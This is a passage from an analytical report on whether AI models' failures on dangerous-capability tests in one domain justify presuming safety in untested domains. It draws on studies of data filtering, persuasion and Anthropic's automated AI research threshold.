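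Real abilities may not follow a normal distribution either. Xie and colleagues warn that they may be skewed or form several clusters, and *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) reports that statistical tests reject normality for most benchmarks. The shape matters most when the margin is wide, because the estimate then depends on rare, extreme cases. If *e* followed a distribution with heavier tails (a *t*-distribution with four degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation), the chance would triple to 0.9% after an average score but fall from 9% to 7% after a near miss. Training aimed at one domain could produce such extremes by making a model far better there than its general ability would suggest.

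The illustration also measures every domain on the same scale, in standard deviations across models. An untested domain has no scores to calculate a standard deviation from, and a handful may not be enough. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) describes a task with only two earlier scores, on which the next model scored 15 standard deviations above their mean. When two scores happen to be close together, almost any third one looks extreme. Even with plenty of scores, +2 in biology and +2 in hacking need not be equally dangerous, because they only measure how a model compares with other models.

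### When the models are all similar

The 0.68 correlation comes from models of widely varying strength. Current frontier models are much closer in strength, which alone can make the correlation look weaker among them, an effect statisticians call *restriction of range*.

Suppose the relation *y* = 0.68*x* + *e* holds for all models, but the standard deviation of *x* among frontier models is only 0.5. The predictable part of *y* then has a variance of 0.68² × 0.25, or 0.12, instead of 0.46. The variance of *e* is still 0.54. The test score now accounts for 18% of the variation in *y* instead of 46%, and the correlation falls from 0.68 to 0.42, even though the relation between the two abilities has not changed.

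Either correlation gives the right answer if the developer uses it with the standard deviations from the same group of models, but mixing groups can understate the risk. A developer who took the correlation of 0.68 from the wide group and a standard deviation of 0.5 from the frontier group would calculate the standard deviation of *e* as 0.37 instead of 0.73. The chance that a near-miss model could carry out the untested route would then appear to be 0.4% when it is 9%.

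In real data, the choice of models can reverse a correlation as well as weaken it. *BenchScope* (2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.64 between MATH, a test of competition maths, and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, in a selected group of 188 models. Across all 4,576 models on the same leaderboard, the correlation was positive. Adjusting for model size within the small group barely changed the negative correlation, so something else about the selection or the models' training must also have contributed.

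Small groups of models can also produce misleadingly high correlations. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) found a correlation of 0.99 between a test of professional work and a test of web search. They caution that the figure reflects which five models had taken both tests, not a meaningful relationship between the tasks.

Removing the effects of model size or release date gives a rough idea of how much correlation would remain among similar models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, notes that the average correlation in Kearns's data fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size. When Zhu made a similar adjustment for release date, using the scores of 96 versions of frontier models on 12 benchmarks, the strongest factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% range for this drop ran from −5 to 33 percentage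 points, so the data are also compatible with no drop.

### How well such forecasts work on real benchmarks

Smola used the same formula as the illustration, the mean of a normal distribution given the known scores, to predict models' scores on benchmarks they had not been tested on. He estimated the correlations from one set of models and checked the predictions on others. He measured accuracy by *R*², the share of the variation that the predictions explain, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

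| Data | Models | Benchmarks | *R*² from five well-chosen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects from MMLU | 5,452 | 57 | 0.92 |
| Scores pooled from nine leaderboards | 118 | 114 | About 0.6 |
| Scores from papers and model cards | 83 | 49 | Between −0.09 and 0.05 |

The illustration would give an *R*² of 0.62 with five tests, close to the result for the pooled leaderboards, so its assumptions are roughly right for ordinary benchmarks. But Smola picked benchmarks that predict the others well, whereas developers choose hazard tests for other reasons.

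The last row is the most worrying for a developer. Only about a third of those scores were available, too few to estimate the correlations well. For one way of choosing the five benchmarks, the formula implied an *R*² of 0.76, but the predictions were slightly worse than guessing the average. The developer could have discovered this only by checking the predictions against real results. Smola also found that when he left a whole group of benchmarks out of the selection, the chosen benchmarks predicted that group no better than random ones did.

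Zeng and Papailiopoulos did better with a method designed for incomplete data. They collected 2,604 scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some of them, and predicted the hidden ones with a median error of 4.6 points out of 100. Removing all the other benchmarks in the same category made no detectable difference, which supports the idea that tests in one domain can predict results in another. However, their 90% prediction intervals were about 27 points wide. If the method predicted a score of 40 on a hazard test with a threshold of 50, the developer could not confidently rule out a score above the threshold.

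They also simulated the release of a new model, predicting its scores from earlier models' data and a few of its own known scores. Across 27 models, the median error was 9.2 points with one known score and 4.8 points with five. Both figures slightly understate the error, because the known scores are counted as predictions with no error.

Zhu withheld one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. For four benchmarks of professional or agentic work, the average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and a three-factor version explained 81%. Release date and size alone explained 46%, the same share that a single test with a correlation of 0.68 explains in the illustration. Such a test might therefore add little to what a developer already knows.

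Like Ruan and colleagues, these researchers all had other models' scores on the benchmark they were predicting, and the number of those scores affects accuracy. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) predicted results on four image benchmarks from models' scores on other benchmarks. The average error was between 0.11 and 0.21 when only one other model had a score on the target benchmark, and between 0.04 and 0.10 with the most models available (64 or 128).

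*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) comes closer to the case of an untested route. It left out one language at a time and used that language's features and results from the other languages to predict how well models would solve maths problems in it. The predictions were within about 3 percentage points for a language's average difficulty and 6 points for a particular model. But language features explained 92% of the differences between languages and only 23% of individual models' departures from the general pattern. Apertus-70B scored 23% in English, against a predicted 75%. On a hazard test, an equally large underestimate would mean missing a dangerous ability. Predicting from biology to hacking is also harder, because the tasks change as well as the language.

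Other researchers try to estimate how hard a task is before any model attempts it. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) predicts scores on a new benchmark from a written description. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate both questions and models on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and scientific knowledge. If a question demands level 4 on a scale where a model reaches only level 2, they predict that the model will fail. In tests with 15 models and 63 tasks, their method predicted success on questions from unfamiliar benchmarks better than methods that learned directly from the text of the questions.

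Ratings like these could replace some of the guesswork about thresholds. Judging from the illustration, that would be more useful than a better estimate of the correlation. The ratings would still need testing on long operations in which a human attacker helps the model.

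## What makes a model weak in a tested domain and strong in an untested one?

A model's score on one benchmark reliably predicts its score on another only if developers trained it in much the same way as earlier models, and with hazards they often don't. Developers list dangerous domains, write tests for them, and then use much the same list to decide which data to remove from training and which requests the model should refuse. This lowers the model's scores in the domains they test but may leave its other abilities unchanged.

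A model that fails a biology test because its developer removed the biology data could still be very capable in every other domain. In the earlier invented example, a failure lowered the chance that a model could carry out an untested route from 20% to 8%. Suppose that removing the data raises the failure rate from 30% to 90% for models that can carry out the route, and from 90% to 97% for models that can't. A failure then lowers the chance only from 20% to about 19%. Removing the data makes the model safer in biology, but it also makes the biology test almost useless as evidence about other domains.

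### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to test the effects of filtering training data. The strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats, which removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. The filtered and unfiltered models still trained on the same amount of text.

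O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on these questions, compared with 25% for guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance in a harder format, where they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

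The hazard scores alone would have made the filtered model look much weaker than it was. But neither model was strong by the standards of its time, so the experiment doesn't show how cleanly a developer could remove biology knowledge from a frontier model.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments from the training data instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology, other sciences or the humanities. An unfiltered model could predict medical text equally well when trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

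Across thousands of existing models, clinical knowledge correlates almost perfectly with general ability. Rathi and Radford broke this correlation by changing the training data. The existing models' developers had let them learn medicine along with everything else, so the correlation poorly predicts the clinical knowledge of a model whose developer did not let it learn medicine.

Filtering also reduced medical performance more in larger models, because the unfiltered models improved faster with size than the filtered ones. If this trend continues, a filtered model's weakness in the tested domain will become a worse guide to its other abilities as models grow.

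Companies' own experiments have had smaller effects. Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a filter that lowered a medium-sized model's score on hazard questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. The model showed no significant loss on the harmless tests. In another attempt, the researchers added a second check, using the method that had best recognised harmful text in advance, and the hazard score rose slightly. A developer's statement that it filtered the data therefore does not show whether the model lost any ability.

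OpenAI tried a milder intervention on gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets and reused the filters for weapons-related data that it had built for GPT-4o. They found that gpt-oss scored about the same on biology as o4-mini, a model with similar general scores whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. A model may need only some of the many documents that cover the same facts, which would explain why halving the data had so little effect when removing nearly all of it had so much.

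According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. If so, filtering is more likely to explain why a model fails a quiz about pathogens than why it fails a long practical task.

A model that has the relevant knowledge can also look weak in a tested domain because it refuses to answer. The released gpt-oss scored 0.0 on a test of long written answers about biological threats because it declined to answer. After OpenAI trained a version to comply and gave it further biology training, that version outscored the human experts. A score of zero caused by refusals therefore isn't evidence that a model lacks ability in biology, let alone in another domain.

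### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its hacking score

The Chinese company Moonshot AI applied the same idea to cyber operations. Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed cyber-related material from both the training text and the *reinforcement-learning environments*, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards for success. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot kept the general coding material. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

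| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, without the cyber material | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with the cyber material | 90.5% |

The filter raised the share of tasks the model could not solve from 9.5% to 19%, and the model went from scoring above DeepSeek's model to scoring below it. If a developer had set a capability threshold at 85% of tasks solved, the unfiltered version would have crossed it and the released version would not. Yet the two versions probably wrote ordinary software about equally well. The released version's failure would therefore be weak evidence that it lacked the skill for a threat route that relied on ordinary programming.

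The same numbers also support a common cause. Without the filter, K3.1 Pro scored 57 points higher than K3. Filtering out the material that most obviously taught hacking reduced that gain by less than 10 points. Some of the remaining gain may have come from security content that the filter missed, but an improvement this large more likely came from general gains in coding and in carrying out long tasks.

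Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot saw hacking ability rise steadily as it scaled up the later stages of training. The company traced the rise to security content in its general data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Maier concludes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. Hacking was not the goal, but a developer who includes security tasks in training is still training the skill.

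In July 2026, NIST published the results of a joint British and American test of K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Three months later, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which it had built by training K3 further. AISI found that the filtered model performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges, though neither completed AISI's hardest range. K3's low score in July reflected how much further training it had received by then, and was a poor guide to what the underlying model could learn.

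### Training a model to persuade

Developers can also strengthen an ability that nobody tests as a hazard. Political persuasion is a useful example because it depends on how people react and because neither OpenAI's Preparedness Framework nor Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for it.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them to take one side. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the model's effect by comparing participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

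| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute, all models | +1.59 |
| Ten times the training compute, open models with identical chat training | +1.83 |
| Ten times the training compute, models with their developers' own later training | +0.32 (95% range −1.18 to 1.85) |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of the same size | +3.50 |
| Separate model selects the most persuasive reply, open models | +2.32 |
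| Separate model selects the most persuasive reply, developers' models | +0.63 |
| Prompt to rely on facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | +2.29 |
| Information about the person | +0.43 |

When Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of different sizes the same chat training, the larger ones were more persuasive. Tests of general ability would probably have been a fair guide to persuasiveness among those models, but they would have been a poor guide among models that companies had trained further in their own ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), although both probably took several times as much computing power to train. The gap between that version and another version of GPT-4o was larger than the 3.19 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

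The persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9 when a separate model picked the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A developer who had seen the small model fail tests in biology, hacking and autonomous work would reasonably, but wrongly, have expected it to be less persuasive than GPT-4o. However, the small model had help from a version of GPT-4o, which picked its replies.

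The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. A developer who took a poor accuracy score as a sign of general weakness would have underestimated how persuasive the newer model was.

These results come from paid participants and models from 2025 or earlier, and a shift in someone's stated opinion is much less serious than severe harm. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later. The study is still strong evidence that a model's persuasive power depends heavily on choices made late in training, so a developer would need to measure that power again after changing those choices.

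### Models built for one science

Some models are strong in one domain because they were trained only on data from that domain. *Protein language models* learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as a chatbot learns from text. Similar models work with genomes or molecules. Like the toxicity tool mentioned earlier, they would fail every test of hacking or autonomous work. Some could still help a skilled person design something harmful, and developers usually release these models' weights.

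Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of this kind with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. They removed viral proteins from the training data of some and then asked each model to predict how mutations affect proteins. They scored the predictions by their rank correlation with laboratory results:

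| Gain from the smallest to the largest model | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Viral proteins | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Other proteins | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The filter cut the larger model's gain on viral proteins to about a third but left its gain on other proteins unchanged. As with medicine in the text models, the gap between the filtered subject and its neighbours grew with model size. Most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and some other families showed almost none, so a test on one of those could have missed it.

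Some developers already leave viral data out of the training of biological models. Maiwald and colleagues mention Evo 2, a genome model trained without viruses that infect eukaryotes (which include people, animals and plants), and ESM3-open, trained without a large set of viral proteins. But further training may undo this protection. In Maiwald and colleagues' own experiment, training on the missing data restored the lost performance, and the computing time for the largest model cost about $80. If a filtered open-weight model fails a hazard test, the result is therefore weak evidence about what the model could do after someone modified it, even in the tested domain.

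### What tools do to the distinction

A developer could apply the inference only to general-purpose models. This restriction is sensible, because nothing in a specialised model such as a protein model links ability in biology to ability in hacking. Even then, the inference can fail, because general-purpose models now use tools, and a tool can supply what the model lacks.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by having models answer 1,000 questions twice, once from memory and once with a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models had lost the facts but could still use them well when the passage supplied them. O'Brien has since argued that filtering alone isn't enough for open-weight models, and that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will fail as models improve.

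O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could search for it directly, so the model adds little. This is a fair reply when a search is all the attacker needs. It is less convincing when the tool is a specialised scientific model, because many people would not know how to run one or interpret its results, and a general-purpose model might help them do both.

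The two models could then be more dangerous together than either one's test results suggest. The general-purpose model might fail a test of biological design alone, and the specialised model would fail every test except design. In a harmless example from the persuasion study, the small Llama model became as persuasive as GPT-4o only when a second model chose its replies.

Restricting the inference to general-purpose models works only if developers test them with the tools that users will have. A company that runs a model on its own servers can control some of those tools. It loses that control once it releases the weights, and new specialised models may appear after the test.

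### When broad training lifts everything

Targeted interventions are exceptions, but a defender of the inference could argue that their effect is small compared with that of broad training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes joint reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains, with "consistent gains in every domain." Models can also learn from very little data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. If most abilities improve together and filters miss some of the data they are meant to remove, very few models should be weak in one domain and strong in all the others.

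*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether models can develop unsafe abilities from data that has passed a filter, and whether filtering one domain can substantially change ability in another. Experiments so far have found only small side effects outside the filtered subject, but they cover few subjects and mostly small models.

If a developer did nothing to limit a model's abilities in biology and the model still fails a biology test, it probably gained less from its training in general, which is some evidence that it is weak at hacking too. But when the developer has filtered biology out of the training data, broad training will have raised the model's abilities everywhere except in the domain tested, so it is probably better at hacking than its biology result suggests. Outsiders can't tell which case applies unless the developer explains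 how it trained the model.

### What a developer would have to disclose

O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering their data for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, how they did it or how well it worked. OpenAI, for example, says it processed GPT-5's data with "rigorous filtering" and safety classifiers that help exclude harmful or sensitive content. This description doesn't show whether GPT-5 scored lower in biology than its general ability would suggest.

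The most useful disclosure about filtering would be the scores of two versions of the same model, one with the filter and one without. In the bell-curve illustration, suppose a model would have scored 1.5 in biology, a near miss, but filtering lowered its score to 0, the average. The filtered score would imply a 5% chance that at least one of 20 untested routes is dangerous. The unfiltered score would imply a 55% chance, which is the better estimate for domains the filter did not affect.

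Moonshot published such a comparison for hacking, but used its own test. Training a second frontier model for comparison would usually cost too much. A developer could instead compare two small models, much as Chen and colleagues compared medium-sized ones. Small models may understate the effect, though, because it grew with scale in studies by Rathi and Radford and by Maiwald and colleagues.

A cheaper option would be to give the filtered model the missing facts and test whether it can reason with them. If it still failed a demanding test of this kind, the cause would be less likely to be missing knowledge and more likely to be a general weakness, so the failure would be stronger evidence of weakness in other domains. The questions would have to be harder than those in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, which they designed to be trivial for anyone who had read the passage.

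The developer would also have to list the skills it deliberately trained, including commercial ones such as selling or negotiating, which might carry over to manipulation. "Hundreds of domains" is too vague, because an outsider needs to know whether an untested threat route depends on one of the trained skills. For each failed test, the developer should state whether it had switched off refusals and which tools the model could use.

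Some of these details could help attackers, since a list of removed data would show them what to put back. Developers could share those details only with government testers such as AISI. They would have less reason to withhold which domains they had changed the training data for and how much this affected test scores. Someone judging the untested routes needs that information most.

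## If a model fails in its strongest domain, are the other domains safe?

Training can make a model much better in some domains than in others, so a developer might test it in its strongest domain. If the model can't do dangerous work there, it presumably can't do it in weaker domains either. One good test could then replace many, and the developer wouldn't need to know how closely the model's abilities are correlated across domains. Similarly, if a chess club's champion can't beat a visiting grandmaster, the other members probably can't either.

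### Why Anthropic tests only AI research

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic applies its threshold for automated research to any field where fast progress could threaten international security or quickly upset the global balance of power. These fields include energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but for now the company evaluates only AI research.

Anthropic gives three reasons for this. AI research "likely plays to AI systems' current strengths," it is easier to assess than other fields, and it could by itself speed up AI progress so much that every other threat would develop very quickly.

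Only the claim that models are currently strongest at AI research supports the inference to other fields. Ease of assessment is a good reason to start with AI research, but it has no bearing on whether a model that falls short there is harmless in robotics. The danger of faster AI progress is a good reason to watch AI research closely. While humans still do most of that research, faster progress is also less likely to produce other dangerous abilities suddenly. But a model could already have those abilities, or gain them through ordinary training.

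Anthropic had already used this argument in its February 2026 risk report, where it called AI research its "early proxy" for automated research in all the key domains and concluded that the risk in any of them was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, accepts the conclusion but finds that Anthropic's evidence does not establish it.

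METR thought the early-proxy claim was probably correct, but it wanted an explicit argument that automated AI research would become dangerous before automated research in areas such as biological weapons or cybersecurity. Anthropic could have compared models with human experts in each field, run randomised trials of how much models help people working in it, or asked specialists who had tried to automate their own work. For very weak models, simple benchmark scores might have been enough. METR did not investigate the claim in depth because it lacked expertise in some of the other fields, so its agreement is an informed opinion rather than a finding. The policy Anthropic adopted in July repeats the claim in half a sentence and includes no such comparison.

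### METR's measure of general autonomy

METR has itself used a broad measure in place of separate tests for each threat. In 2024, it published a set of tasks that measure how well models work on their own, the hardest of which take experienced people a week. METR wrote that the tasks measured something like the ability to do professional-level engineering and research alone in a variety of domains, and were not closely tied to particular threat models. It designed them to isolate core abilities to reason, explore and recover from errors.

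Any threat route that requires a model to work unaided for days would draw on these abilities, whatever its subject. A poor result is therefore evidence that the model would fail at many such routes, including some that nobody has listed. This argument rests partly on the model lacking a prerequisite skill, and it is weak when a human attacker does the planning and needs the model only for specialist knowledge. METR recognized the gap between its tasks and real threats, and wrote that it would like to make tasks that corresponded more clearly to the steps of concrete threat models.

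A progress report by METR (2025) describes a more specific use for such measurements. METR plans to assess regularly whether the AI industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. The assessments would combine capability evaluations of the most advanced models with evidence of real-world effects, extrapolation, and information from the companies. A model that escapes control has to act on its own, so general autonomy measures this danger much more directly than it measures the danger of a chemist getting help from a chatbot. METR can therefore use autonomy scores to assess loss of control without assuming that they also measure chemical weapons risk.

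### The domain closest to its threshold

The inference works in chess because all the members play the same game against the same opponent. Hazard domains have different thresholds, and a model can be past a low one in a field where it is fairly weak. The scores here are invented, and cryptanalysis is the study of how to break codes:

| Domain | Model's ability | Capability threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
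| AI research | 70 | 90 | 20 below |
| Cryptanalysis | 60 | 55 | 5 above |
| Robotics research | 50 | 80 | 30 below |

This model is strongest in AI research and falls well short of the threshold there, yet it is already dangerous in cryptanalysis. Testing its strongest domain therefore missed the danger. The developer should have tested the domain where ability minus threshold is largest. But to pick that domain with confidence, the developer would need to know the model's ability and the threshold in every domain, and would then have no need to infer the other domains' safety from a single test.

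A rough ranking might be enough if one domain led by a wide margin, but the leading domain seems to differ between models. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra led in maths but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, which is a large part of AI research. Anthropic's choice may therefore suit its own models better than OpenAI's.

The ranking can also change between tests. If the invented model gained three points a month more in cryptanalysis than in AI research, cryptanalysis would become its strongest domain in less than four months. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. But someone has to notice the change first, which is less likely in a field where the company runs no tests.

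### What it takes to double the pace of AI progress

Anthropic would consider its threshold met if the pace of AI progress doubled, or if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. To judge a doubling, it compares the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

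Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a company whose progress each year is a factor of three from more computing power and another factor of three from more efficient algorithms, or nine in total. At twice the pace, the company makes two years of progress in one, a factor of 9 × 9, or 81. If computing power still grows only threefold, better algorithms must account for the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in a single year.

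The researchers would have to speed up by even more, because they also need computing power to test their ideas, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. In that model, researchers would have to work nine times as fast to make algorithms improve three times as fast.

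We can use the same model to compare AI research with a field that needs no experiments, where progress depends only on how fast people think and calculate:

| Speed of researchers' work | Algorithmic progress | AI progress overall | Progress in a field without experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times normal | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times | 4 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times | 9 times |

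When researchers work four times as fast, AI progress is 1.5 times its normal pace, so Anthropic would correctly judge that it has not doubled. If models sped up theorists just as much, a purely theoretical field would be moving four times as fast. A developer could therefore report a reassuring result in AI research after models had transformed another field, even if the models were no better at that field's work than at AI research.

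The comparison makes the simplifying assumption that new ideas do not get harder to find. Cotra thinks they do. After some months of faster progress, Cotra thinks, Anthropic's researchers would need about a tenfold speed-up to keep AI progress at twice its old pace. Cotra calls this figure very uncertain but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold speed-up.

Research on energy, robotics and most weapons depends on physical experiments, which a model can do less to speed up. So AI research is a plausible early warning for those fields, at least where the danger comes from faster research, but a much less plausible one for mathematics or cryptanalysis. Measuring the pace of research may also miss a single discovery, which might be all an attacker needs.

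### Was the AI research threshold met?

For the February report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6, because the model had reached the top of the scale on most of the company's autonomy tests. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR objected that the lowest probability staff could choose was below 50%, which could mean anything from zero to nearly even odds.

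Five people initially gave more worrying answers. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure but warned that selective follow-ups could bias the results towards low risk. One of the five never directly answered the question.

METR also argued that ruling out full automation was not enough, because progress might still speed up enormously if AI wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose only the overall direction. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests and partly because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous science. Evidence from public use covers every field, but it becomes available only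 after release.

Anthropic had updated the threshold by the time of its August report. That report also covered Model 2, an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos and that the company does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low, though *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the company as noticeably less sure than before. AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

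METR reviewed this judgment in November, with access to the unredacted report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that the figures in the private report implied progress 1.97 times as fast as the baseline, just below the threshold of two. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by then.

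Outsiders can't settle the question. On the same day, METR published its wider study of Anthropic, which found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. Cotra, who had not seen the redacted material either, concluded from the public version that the company had already crossed the threshold.

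In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, but that this was uncertain. The next day, it declared in a securities filing that the threshold had been met. In the filing, which Zinner quotes, Anthropic bases the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count a doubling it expects as well as one it observes.

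The filing also suggests that this measure may give late warning. Anthropic wrote that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators," since a benchmark trend can reveal faster progress only after researchers have done the work behind it. It admitted that it had previously recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards. If a company notices late that its leading domain has sped up, a domain some months behind could reach its own threshold before anyone checks.

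AI research has been easier to assess than other fields, but that advantage has also shrunk. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

Once a developer expects its models to cross the threshold in their strongest domain, it can no longer cite failure there as a reason to skip tests in other domains. A model that crosses the threshold may still be safe in those domains, but this argument no longer supports presuming so. Anthropic can perhaps still apply the argument to Mythos 5.2, with the uncertainty it acknowledges, but not to the future models on which it based its decision.

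Anthropic's policy has no replacement test ready. At this threshold, the company plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic checks of Claude's behaviour, better internal searches for ways around its safeguards, and published risk reports with outside review. These plans could reduce the danger from models that automate AI research, but none of them tests how well a model does research in energy or robotics. Weapons are a partial exception because the policy has separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on December 2.

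### Mathematics and cryptanalysis in 2026

A field can advance quickly while AI research remains close to its threshold, as mathematics has. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, who writes on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025. The most resolved in any earlier year was four, so mathematicians and their AI systems were now resolving these problems at least 16 times as fast.

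The advance extended beyond finding counterexamples, which are single cases that prove a general claim false. djbinder found that, among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Most of those six months passed before Anthropic declared its threshold met, and the first few weeks fell before July 15, when by most accounts its models were still just short of it. This fits the calculation for a field without experiments but doesn't prove it right, because a count of famous problems is a very different measure from the pace of AI progress, and developers may have put unusual effort into problems that would attract attention.

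The case also does not show that a model that fell short in AI research was dangerous in other fields. Solving an open problem in mathematics is not a severe harm, and no developer needs a capability threshold for it. But the case is a reason not to assume, without evidence, that models' capabilities in other fields will advance no faster than their capabilities in AI research between one risk report and the next.

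Cryptanalysis is a harder test, because it uses much of the same mathematics and a breakthrough could expose private communications and financial systems. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers reporting results that an internal Claude model had found in *lattice cryptography*. These encryption methods rely on problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers designed them to withstand quantum computers. Three of the papers support the security of some kinds of lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026). The fourth describes a new attack.

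The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about lattices with extra structure in *quasi-polynomial* time. That means the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but much more slowly than exponentially. Encryption designers want the best attack to take exponential time or close to it, so that a modest increase in key size puts the attack out of reach.

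The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, examined the result in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026). The panel found that the algorithm does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards based on structured lattices. It expects the attack to improve, but still advises organisations to continue moving to quantum-resistant encryption.

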